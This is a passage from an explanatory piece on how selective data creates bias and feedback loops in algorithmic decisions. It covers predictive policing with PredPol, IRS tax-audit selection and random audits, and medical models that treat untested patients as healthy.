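The best-known system is PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed and released in 2011, according to The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology. They borrowed the method from seismology. An earthquake temporarily raises the chance of another nearby, and the designers assumed that crime clusters in the same way because burglars return to the same streets and gang attacks provoke retaliation.

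PredPol divides a city into boxes 500 feet square. Its forecast for each box is a steady background rate plus a temporary increase for every recent crime there:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the forecast rate on day t, μ is the background rate and the sum runs over past crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. The number θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.05 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. Just after a crime, the forecast rises to 0.07. A week later it is 0.06, and after a month it is almost back to 0.05. Each day, officers go to the boxes with the highest forecasts.

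The formula uses the type, place and time of past crimes. It does not include the race of the residents or how many officers were in the box to see what happened there.

That second omission matters more for some crimes than others. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) distinguish discovered crimes, which officers observe on patrol, from reported crimes, which residents bring to the police. Only discovered crimes depend directly on where the department sent its patrols, and they are a small part of the total. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) attributes about 80% of crime reports to victims and witnesses and about 6% to police at the scene. Drug possession is an exception because it seldom has a victim who calls the police.

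### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime because they could estimate drug use without police records. They built a synthetic population of Oakland, California, a computer-generated set of residents with the city's demographic make-up, and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

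Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, apart from differences in population density, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other parts of the city.

Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each part of the city. Following its predictions, police would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across the groups. The test included no feedback, so the algorithm was reproducing a skew already in the records.

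The simulation added feedback by increasing observed crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police and including the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then assigned a growing share of the city's predicted crime to the places it was already targeting. The 20% is an assumption, so the simulation shows how a feedback loop could form but not how strong it is in any real city.

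Critics objected that people don't always use drugs where they live. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. She added that the feedback result doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates, because the extra records accumulate wherever police go.

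### Two areas and an urn

Ensign and colleagues wanted to prove why such a loop occurs. They reduced the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B, and represented the crime records as coloured balls in an urn. The process runs as follows:

1. Put one red ball in the urn for each recorded crime in A and one black ball for each recorded crime in B.
2. Each day, draw a ball at random, return it, and send the officer to the area of that colour.
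3. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
4. If the officer finds one, add another ball of that colour. If not, leave the urn as it is.

Patrols are meant to be split in proportion to crime, so two areas with the same crime rate should get equal shares. Ensign and colleagues show that an area's long-run share is instead random, following a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting records. If the records start with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, A's long-run share averages 60% and will usually fall between 50% and 70%. If they start with one crime each, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The split does not tend to return to one half, because an area that gets 60% of the patrols also supplies 60% of the new records.

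Now suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. The correct share for B is 52.4%. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, the probability that the next ball added is black matches that share. But once B's share has risen to 52.4%, the probability becomes 54.8%, and the share keeps rising past the correct value. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run every patrol goes to B.

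With 50 balls of each colour at the start, B's share on the average path reaches 60% after about 7,000 recorded crimes and 90% only after more than a trillion. Over any realistic period, the starting records and early luck would matter more than a one-point difference in crime. The loop runs faster when crime rates differ more. It also runs faster when old records drop out of the data, because each new record then carries more weight.

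Ensign and colleagues included both effects when they applied the urn to Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They compared the area with the most recorded drug crime with the area that had the second most, and then with a random area. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 days each, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The last column of the table comes from putting the same crime rates into their formula for a mixture of discovered and reported crimes.

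| | Busiest area and second busiest | Busiest area and random area |
|---|---|---|
| Starting records | 609 and 379 | 609 and 7 |
| Estimated drug-use incidents per day | 3.69 and 2.82 | 3.69 and 2.36 |
| Correct share of patrols for the busiest area | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Long-run share, discovered crimes only | 100% | 100% |
| Long-run share, discovered and reported crimes weighted equally | 59.9% | 65.9% |

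The starting records can be misleading. The random area had 39% of the pair's estimated drug use but only 7 of the pair's 616 recorded crimes.

### Adding residents' reports

Reported crimes are added to the urn whether or not an officer visits, so giving them more weight brings B's share closer to the correct value. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the correct share is 52.4%. B's long-run share is 53.6% if discovered and reported crimes have equal weight, and 62.4% if discovered crimes carry 90% of the weight. If discovered crimes carry only 6%, the error is less than 0.1 percentage points.

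As Ensign and colleagues emphasise, reports reduce the error but do not remove it. Their formula also implies that the error is small for any system that relies mainly on calls from the public. But the formula assumes that residents in both areas report crime in proportion to how much there is. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and acknowledge considerable evidence against it.

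### Correcting for where the police went

When the officer finds a crime, the corrected algorithm draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two balls have different colours. If 90% of the balls are red, the colour for A, this discards 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B.

Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%, and the officer makes 900 patrols in A and 100 in B. The officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. After the discards, about 9 records remain from each area, which matches their equal crime rates.

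Discarding records this way is a form of inverse weighting. The chance of keeping a record from A equals B's share of the patrols, which with two areas is proportional to one over A's share. A department could also keep every record and divide each area's count by its chance of a patrol. In the example, 90 ÷ 0.9 and 10 ÷ 0.1 both equal 100. With discarding, a department can filter the data before they enter software it can't alter, but it throws away 82 of the 100 records in the example.

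When a system uses both reported and discovered crimes, only the discovered ones go through the filter. In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn settled close to 56.7% and 61.0%, with or without reported crimes.

Ensign and colleagues then tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm. They retrained it each day on the previous 180 days of data and simulated a year 300 times. Without the correction, the patrol shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level. With it, they fluctuated around the right level, but with more noise than in the urn model.

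Like other inverse weighting, the correction needs overlap, meaning that every area must have some chance of a patrol. The simulations ensured this by choosing the day's area by lottery, weighted by the forecasts. In practice, PredPol gives officers a list of the highest-ranked boxes. A box that never makes the list produces no patrol data, like an applicant below a fixed cutoff, unless officers happen to pass through it. The department would otherwise have to send some patrols there to collect data. Ensign and colleagues also expect technical difficulties with many areas, because each area's chance of a patrol becomes very small.

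### The makers' reply

PredPol's makers say these studies don't model the system they sell. According to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021), PredPol says it doesn't use data on arrests, drug offences or traffic citations. Azavea, which created the rival system HunchLab, says its models cover property and violent crimes and use victims' reports.

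Lum replied that the Oakland data included drug incidents that led to no arrest, and that reports can be as skewed as arrests. Police departments also have some control over the inputs. The Markup found that departments had used PredPol to forecast drug crime, with nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions in Piscataway, New Jersey. The company's chief executive replied that police agencies make their own decisions.

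The makers also argue that patrols deter crime instead of uncovering more of it. If so, recorded crime in a targeted box should fall and so should its forecast, the opposite of a runaway loop. Akpinar and colleagues review field experiments on deterrence, which have given mixed results. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that patrols at predicted locations reduced crime. In Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones. Officers there made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, so the patrols could have added very little to the arrest records. The Pittsburgh team had compared ten forecasting methods before choosing its own, and a simple moving average of past crimes captured more crime on average than the aftershock model (*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, 2020).

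### Arrests in Los Angeles

The most direct field evidence on race comes from a randomised experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, either PredPol's algorithm or the division's crime analyst, chosen at random, drew a map of 20 boxes for officers to patrol when they had time. The officers didn't know which had drawn the map. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

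*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on algorithm days with arrests on analyst days. The published version discloses that Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and were its directors. The table adds up the paper's figures for the three divisions, with one division's algorithm-day figures scaled up to match its number of analyst days.

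| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the three divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black / Latino / white share | 41% / 45% / 14% | 41% / 46% / 13% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black / Latino / white share | 49% / 40% / 12% | 56% / 34% / 10% |

The algorithm barely changed the number of arrests across the divisions and did not change their ethnic make-up, but arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. Its boxes had about twice as much recorded crime as the analysts' boxes, and arrests per crime were unchanged in two divisions and lower in the third.

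The Black share of arrests inside the boxes was seven points higher on algorithm days. By the researchers' test, which allows for differences between the divisions, such a gap could easily be chance, but 495 arrests are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Arrests of Black people inside the boxes rose from 82 to 182, and for people living in the targeted places, that count may matter more than the rate per crime.

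The experiment shows that the algorithm was not clearly worse than the analysts. It can't show whether the analysts were fair, and Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell whether arrests in general are biased. The experiment also doesn't test for a feedback loop. Days using the algorithm's maps alternated with days using the analyst's maps in the same division, so both sets of maps drew on the same crime records, and any distortion from the algorithm's patrols would have affected the analyst's maps too.

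### Crimes that nobody reports

Police departments can avoid the urn's problem by using only victims' reports, as the makers say they do. Akpinar and colleagues tested what happens when victims in some districts report less often. They used a 2014 chamber of commerce survey in Bogotá, Colombia, which asked roughly 10,000 people whether they had been victims of a crime and whether they had told the police. Depending on which of the city's 19 districts they lived in, 5% to 18% of respondents had been victims within half a year, and 13% to 33% of those victims had reported the crime.

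Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate, 18%, and the lowest reporting rate, 13%. In Kennedy, the figures were 13% and 28%. Given their populations, Kennedy had about 1.6 times as many victims as Usaquén but 3.4 times as many who reported a crime. An analyst can't tell from the records whether a crime went unreported or never happened.

The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched the survey, then deleted crimes in each district at the rate they went unreported there. They trained an aftershock model similar to PredPol's on the remaining data and had it choose 50 hot spots a day from a grid of one-kilometre squares. Because they had simulated the crime, they knew where the true hot spots were.

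On average, the model predicted only 20.4% as many hot spots as Usaquén truly had, but 126.1% as many as Kennedy had. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with low reporting, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy to be chosen. A moving-average model gave similar results, so the aftershock formula did not cause the disparities. Patrols had no effect on the data in the simulation, so selection bias in the reports was enough to misdirect the police without feedback.

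One remedy is to divide each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This gave most districts roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares, because a single rate for a whole district can't show which of its streets had more unreported crime. A survey detailed enough to fix that would need a representative sample in each of hundreds of small areas. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) instead changes the fitting of the aftershock model to account for missing crimes. Its demonstration is also a simulation modelled on Bogotá.

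In American cities, the direction of the error is hard to predict. Akpinar and colleagues cite research in which 44% of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims were reported, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. If that holds across a city, victims' reports will overstate the share of crime in Black neighbourhoods even if no officer treats anyone unfairly. Elsewhere, distrust of the police could have the opposite effect.

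### Would people do better?

A department that drops its software still has to decide where to send patrols, often using the same records. In a preliminary paper, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) tested how well officers allow for unreported crime. They asked 182 captains of Colombia's national police which of two fictitious neighbourhoods had more crime, and paid them for correct answers. The captains could see the number of reports and the share of crimes that residents reported. For example, 120 reports at a 75% reporting rate means 160 crimes, while 100 reports at a 50% rate means 200, so the second neighbourhood has more crime.

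The captains were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% of the time, worse than chance, when they had to adjust for reporting. More than a third didn't look at the reporting rates, although they could do so for free. An algorithm that made the adjustment for them didn't improve the average, because the captains who ignored reporting rates also overrode its advice. In a version where choosing an area increased the reporting there in the next round, 37% of the captains became stuck overestimating crime in the same place, so a feedback loop can form without any software.

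*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with hot-spot mapping, an older practice in which a department sends patrols to places with many recent crimes. The study ran both on Baltimore's crime records for 300 simulated days. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any crime there, so three officers would detect 87.5% of crimes. The study used eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported crimes.

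PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap in police presence between Black and white neighbourhoods in five of the eight. But by the last day, a hot-spot map using a year or more of records was the most accurate in six settings. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol's bias grew faster than that of hot-spot mapping, although the gap in police presence, one of their measures, changed fastest in most settings under a map using only the last month of records. When the data included all types of crime, the feedback loop tended to send more police to white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland. The direction of the bias depends on a city's records, so a result from one city is a poor guide to another.

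### Predictions in real departments

Every estimate of the loop's size so far comes from a simulation, but field data can show where PredPol's predictions fell and how often they came true. The Markup and Gizmodo found millions of the company's predictions on an unsecured server and analysed 5.9 million of them, covering 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. In 32 of the 38, the most heavily targeted areas had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole, and in 28, the least targeted areas had a higher proportion of white residents.

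The chief executive said that if those areas received more patrol boxes, it was because the people living there reported more crime. The Markup's data show only where the predictions fell, not how much crime there was, so they can't settle whether he was right. The two sides also disagree about whether patrols mainly protect residents or mainly expose them to stops and arrests. In 2018, a team led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that the algorithm would have sent two to four times as many patrols to Latino residents of Indianapolis as to white residents. The team found a way to reduce the gap, though it made the algorithm somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt it, saying that it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. Someone who sees patrols mainly as a source of stops and arrests would consider the same change a benefit.

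It is unclear whether the predictions affected policing at all. In the departments that supplied arrest data, The Markup found no strong correlation between predictions and arrests. Nearly every department refused to say how officers had responded to the predictions. In Los Angeles, an official review found that officers spent less than a minute in most of the predicted locations.

Plainfield, New Jersey, was the only department to provide more than a couple of days of patrol data. Its officers visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, so patrols were unlikely to have deterred the predicted crimes, and the data gave a clean test of accuracy. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 of the 23,631 unvisited predictions matched a reported crime of the right type during the right shift, a success rate below 0.5% overall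 and 0.1% for burglary.

The success rate was low partly because the software issued about 80 predictions a day in Plainfield, where residents never reported more than 22 crimes of all types in one day. Most predictions therefore had to be wrong. The software's boxes may still have been better than random ones, and in Los Angeles they contained more crime than the analysts' boxes. But an officer sent to a Plainfield box would nearly always have found no crime of the predicted type.

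PredPol is no longer on sale. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and was due to close at the end of 2023, moving its customers to a patrol platform run by SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter. SoundThinking, which had bought HunchLab in 2018, hired Geolitica's engineers but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing later that year. Baltimore has used predictive tools since about 2018, and Semsar and colleagues still described it as a user in 2026. The United States has no national ban and no public register of the departments that use such software. In the European Union, the AI Act has since February 2025 prohibited using profiling alone to predict that a particular person will offend, but the ban does not generally cover forecasts about places.

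## Tax audits: a standing random sample

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) learns nothing about errors on tax returns it never examines, much as police learn little about unreported crime in places they don't patrol. But the IRS has also audited a random sample of taxpayers for most tax years since 2001. It routinely uses these audits to train its scoring models and to measure how much tax goes unpaid, whereas Monedo's random loans were a single check on one lender's scorecard.

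### How the IRS picks returns

Most audits are operational, meaning the IRS chose the return because it expected to find an error. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) count about 780,000 operational audits among the 148 million individual returns for 2014. The details of selection are secret, but official documents describe two of the main systems.

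The older system, the Discriminant Function (DIF), scores each return with a formula fitted to separate returns that contain significant errors from those that don't. A higher score makes an audit more likely. The other, the Dependent Database, is used to find people who claim tax credits they aren't entitled to. It checks returns against records such as births and child custody orders, applies rules and risk scores, and selects returns without human review. It selected about three-quarters of the audited returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that is larger for people with children.

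The IRS conducts about 70% of audits by mail. It asks the taxpayer to document a few items and generally disallows the claim if no reply arrives in time. Examiners conduct the rest, which usually cover more complicated returns, in person or by video. Auditing an EITC return costs the agency about $370 if it includes substantial business income and $23 if it doesn't. Even a cheap audit can be serious for the taxpayer, because two-thirds of EITC audits happen before the IRS pays the refund.

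Operational audits cover only returns that already looked suspicious, so a DIF score trained on them would have the same problem as a scorecard trained on approved borrowers. The IRS avoids this by fitting DIF to the random audits alone (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*).

### The National Research Program

The IRS conducts random audits through its National Research Program (NRP). It sorts returns into groups by features such as income, self-employment and credits claimed, then selects returns at random from each group. It samples some groups more heavily than others, so it weights each audited return to make the results represent all taxpayers. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, whereas an operational audit covers only a few issues.

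The agency uses the results to update its selection models and to estimate how much it wrongly pays out in credits and the size of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time. It projected a gap of $688 billion for 2021.

The first sample, for 2001, had about 45,000 returns, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024). From 2006 to 2015 the sample had between 12,500 and 14,200 returns a year. In 2016 the IRS cut it to 3,400 because its resources were shrinking.

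Random audits are expensive because they use skilled examiners on taxpayers who mostly owe little. Among the NRP returns that Henderson and colleagues studied, 53% of random audits found less than $200 owed. At that rate, a sample of 14,000 puts about 7,400 people through a close examination that finds almost nothing owed. Few people bear this burden, since the NRP made up only about 2% of audits for 2014, but critics have long objected to it.

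A random sample removes selection bias, but it doesn't guarantee correct labels. Examiners record only what they find, and they miss things, especially income that passes through partnerships or sits in offshore accounts. To allow for this, the IRS applies a statistical adjustment that raises its estimate of underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. GAO criticised the agency for not investigating why examiners miss so much. A score trained on these audits learns to predict only the errors that examiners can find.

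### Why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often

The IRS does not record race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose 12% of people are Black, and a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the surname three times as common and the neighbourhood twice as common. The odds that this taxpayer is Black rise from 12:88 to 144:88, a probability of 62%. The method assumes the three characteristics are independent within each racial group, which is not strictly true.

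The researchers calculated the audit gap in two ways. The first counts a taxpayer with an estimated 62% probability of being Black as 62% Black and 38% non-Black when averaging audit rates. It understates the gap because each group's average includes some people from the other. The second fits a straight line relating audits to the estimated probability and compares the line's values at 0% and 100%. It overstates the gap if the names and neighbourhoods used to estimate the probability also indicate low income, which can attract audits. To check that the errors ran in these directions, the team matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that state race.

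The true gap should therefore lie between the two results, with the IRS auditing Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. By the lower estimate, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. Results for other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than four times as often as other people. That explains only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates. Between 70% and 73% of the gap came from a difference in audit rates between Black and other EITC claimants, although this share ranges from 32% to 83% under other ways of dividing the gap. Nearly all of the gap arose in mail audits, and the Dependent Database accounted for 78.5% of the gap among EITC claimants.

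Elzayn and colleagues could not tell from the operational audits whether Black claimants underpaid more, so they used 71,878 NRP audits from 2010 to 2014. Black claimants tended to underpay somewhat more, but the IRS audited them more often than other claimants who underpaid by similar amounts.

The researchers then simulated selecting EITC returns using two different targets, keeping the number of audits the same. One was the total tax a person underpaid. The other was the part that came from overclaimed credits, which official documents say the Dependent Database is meant to find. For each target, they simulated a selector with perfect knowledge and a model that had to predict from the information the IRS has. On the lower estimate, the IRS actually audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of others.

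| Target of the audits | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Overclaimed credits, known perfectly | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Total underpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Total underpaid tax, known perfectly | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

Changing the target reversed the gap. The model that predicted overclaimed credits produced audit rates close to the IRS's actual ones, which suggests that the agency's choice of target explains much of the disparity. Imperfect prediction also contributed, since the gap was larger with the model than with perfect knowledge.

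Audits aimed at the two targets find different mistakes. Of the returns with the largest credit overclaims, 80% wrongly claimed a child or other dependent. Black claimants made this error more often, and the researchers suggest this is partly because a rule stops unmarried people from claiming a partner's child, even if they help support the child. The largest total underpayments came mostly from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the EITC, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

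### Any error, or dollars owed

The choice of prediction target also affects which income groups the IRS audits. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, by Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), compared models that predict whether a return understates tax by more than $200 with models that predict the amount. In random audits, both the frequency and the size of errors rose with income. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners more often than any other group except people earning close to $1 million.

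More flexible models predicted more accurately whether a return had any error, but they moved audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Predicting the dollar amount of the error instead moved audits towards high earners and raised much more revenue. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of a $500 error and another has a 40% chance of a $20,000 error. A model that predicts whether there is any error ranks the first return higher, but the expected underpayment is $450 on the first and $8,000 on the second.

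Black and colleagues also tried standard fairness techniques, which reduced some of the differences between income groups but lost a lot of revenue. Requiring audit rates to rise with income lost only a modest amount. Predicting the dollar amount of underpaid tax produced roughly the same pattern of audit rates and raised more revenue.

The obstacle is the cost of the audits. When Black and colleagues chose audits for the highest return on the agency's spending, nearly all of them fell on lower-income taxpayers, even with a model that predicted dollar amounts. Elzayn and colleagues found a similar conflict among EITC claimants. Switching from credits to total tax would raise the share of audited returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%, and the cost of an average audit from about $33 to $345. At the underpayments in the table, the agency would find about $29 per dollar spent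 instead of $178. The $178 figure is too high, because a short mail audit would miss some of what NRP examiners found line by line. Even so, an agency with a fixed number of examiners would have to audit far fewer people to make the switch.

### One budget for revenue and measurement

Random audits measure the tax gap well but find little money, and targeted audits do the reverse. Henderson and colleagues, working with the IRS, looked for a way to do both with one set of audits. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, repeats the following steps each year:

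1. Train a model on past audits to predict how much tax each new return understates.
2. Audit a small number of returns with the highest predictions, if desired.
3. Convert the other predictions into scores that keep the same order. A setting controls how far the scores favour the riskiest returns.
4. Group returns with similar scores into bins.
5. Give each bin a chance of selection proportional to its average score.
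6. Draw a bin by lottery, then draw a return at random from that bin, and repeat until the audit budget runs out.
7. Estimate the total underpayment from the audited returns, using inverse propensity weighting.
8. Add the results to the training data.

Suppose 9,000 low-risk returns each understate tax by $100 and 1,000 high-risk returns each understate it by $2,000, for a total of $2.9 million. The agency can audit 100 returns, and the lottery gives each audit a 20% chance of coming from the low-risk bin and an 80% chance of coming from the high-risk bin. On average, it audits 20 low-risk returns, each representing 450 returns, and 80 high-risk returns, each representing 12.5. The estimate is then 20 × $100 × 450 plus 80 × $2,000 × 12.5, which equals the true $2.9 million. These audits find $162,000 in unpaid tax, while 100 purely random audits would find about $29,000. However, the estimate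 for the 9,000 low-risk returns depends on only 20 audits, so it would vary a good deal if the amounts owed differed.

The researchers tested the method on NRP returns from 2006 to 2014, treating them as the whole population and allowing 600 audits a year. They ran each method on 20 random subsets of the data. In the table, bias is how far the average estimate was from the true value, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimates.

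| How the audits were chosen | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits, total estimated by the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same audits, total estimated from the random ones alone | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
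| Adaptive Bin Sampling, best for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more precise setting | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much tax as random auditing, and its estimates were nearly unbiased. It raised slightly less revenue than auditing only the returns with the highest predictions, but the differences among the targeted methods were small enough that they could be due to chance. The second setting's estimates were as precise as those from a purely random sample of about 215 returns instead of 600.

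For a single year, the biased methods were closer to the truth. Combining bias and spread, the typical error was about 10% for the model's estimate with some random audits, 19% for auditing only the highest predictions, and 25% for the more precise version of Adaptive Bin Sampling, the unbiased method. But the unbiased method's errors tend to cancel out over time. Averaging three independent years would reduce its 25% error to about 14%, while a steady bias of 16% would remain. An agency that used only the biased method would also have no way to measure its bias. Henderson and colleagues consider such estimates unacceptable for many public purposes.

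### What the IRS changed

In September 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency would substantially reduce mail audits focused on the EITC and several other credits. Elzayn and colleagues' estimates stop at tax year 2018, so they can't show whether the racial gap has narrowed since.

The IRS also redesigned the random sample in a way that resembles the research on combining revenue with measurement. For tax year 2019, it chose 4,000 returns with its traditional method and 4,000 with the help of machine-learning models, then dropped the traditional method. The new design has two parts. The first selects 1,500 returns, giving every return some chance of selection and grouping returns by how much they might reveal about new or rarely seen errors, which is a form of exploration. The second selects 2,500 returns whose filers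 are most likely to owe a lot more tax.

Only the first part represents all taxpayers, so the sample that can support a national estimate is about a tenth of its 2015 size. If the designs were equally efficient, the margin of error would be about three times as wide. IRS officials told GAO that uncertainty in the tax gap estimate would grow. The number of EITC returns in the sample fell from more than 2,500 a year to fewer than 500. To compensate, the IRS is studying how to combine random and operational audits, which would require it to correct for how it chose the operational ones.

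GAO found that by August 2025 the IRS had documented how the sampling models work, but that in May it had paused work on a process for validating them.

For operational audits, the agency still uses DIF, which depends on the NRP. It has also built models that look for unusual patterns in current returns without using any audit results, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). One recommends which items on an individual's return to examine, and others flag corporations and large partnerships. These models avoid selective labels, but an unusual return is not necessarily wrong. In a pilot, a model for choosing individual returns found more tax per hour of examiners' time but also led to more audits that changed nothing, and the IRS had not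 decided whether to use it.

TIGTA found that the IRS had no adequate process for showing that its new models outperform the old methods, and recommended using audit results to refine the models. This would correct a model's false alarms but few of the cases it wrongly passes over, just as a lender rarely learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. TIGTA also suggested tracking problems that examiners find on their own, which would help only with returns that are audited. Random audits are needed to find problems in returns that would not otherwise be audited.

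The IRS opened 30% fewer audits of individual returns in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024, and its examinations and collections staff fell from 27,217 to 17,517 between fiscal 2024 and January 2026, CFO Brew reports from TIGTA's figures. The agency's list of active AI projects grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). IRS officials warned GAO that fewer audits may leave too few outcomes to train new models, or to retrain existing ones when a new tax law changes how people behave.

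## Medical testing: when no test is recorded as no disease

The IRS fits its main scoring formula only to returns that it examined at random. Developers of medical models often include patients who were never tested. To identify past patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they look for positive test results in hospital records and count untested patients as free of the disease. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, list models for sepsis and for hospital-acquired infections that work this way. Sepsis models often do so because common definitions of the disease require a laboratory test. Developers also include untested patients because a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to anyone else.

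Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients both have a disease rate of 10%. Doctors test 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, choosing at random within each group, and find 80 and 40 cases. If the hospital records everyone else as healthy, the recorded rates are 8% and 4%. A model trained on these records estimates the second group's risk at half the first's, although the true risks are equal.

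If the model then guides testing, the gap grows. Say the hospital again has 1,200 tests and gives them to the patients with the highest estimated risk. It tests everyone in the first group and finds 100 cases, and it tests 200 people in the second group and finds 20. The recorded rates are now 10% and 2%, so the second group appears to have a fifth of the first group's risk. If the hospital instead tested only patients with an estimated risk above 5%, the second group would get no tests and its recorded rate would fall to zero.

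This loop does more damage than the lender's. Refused applicants added no labels, but untested patients are recorded as healthy even when they have the disease, so new data push the estimate further from the truth. The same happens when undiscovered crime in an unpatrolled neighbourhood is recorded as no crime.

Accuracy tests on the same records also give good models lower scores than they deserve. A perfect model would flag exactly the 200 patients who have the disease, but 80 of them, 20 in the first group and 60 in the second, would count as false alarms.

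### When unequal testing misleads a model

Chang and colleagues use the term "disparate censorship" for a difference in testing rates between groups. They distinguish it from undertesting, where one group gets fewer tests than another at the same level of risk. A healthier group may get fewer tests without being undertested, and a sicker group may be undertested even if both groups are tested at the same rate.

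In their causal diagram, a patient's features, such as vital signs, influence whether the patient has the disease. The recorded label is positive only if the patient has the disease and a doctor orders a test. Only the features and the patient's group influence the doctor's decision, so the true labels are missing at random for an analyst who has both.

Chang and colleagues asked when unequal testing makes a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another. This doesn't happen if the groups have the same features and the same risks, because the model can't distinguish them. In the two-group example, a model that can't distinguish the groups would give everyone a risk of 6%, which is equally too low for both. The original model in that example could rate the groups differently only because its inputs included group membership or features that revealed it.

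When one group has a higher risk of disease, undertesting that group creates a gap in AUC between the groups, because most of the sick patients belong to it. Undertesting the lower-risk group did little harm in the simulations, and the AUC differed by at most about 0.01 between groups. A gap can also appear when doctors apply one standard to groups in which the same symptoms mean different things, as may be true of heart attacks in women and men.

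However, a model can rank patients correctly even when its risk estimates are wrong. If doctors missed half of all cases at random, a model trained on their diagnoses could halve every patient's estimated risk without changing the ranking. A hospital that tested only patients above a fixed risk would then fail to test many whose true risk was above it.

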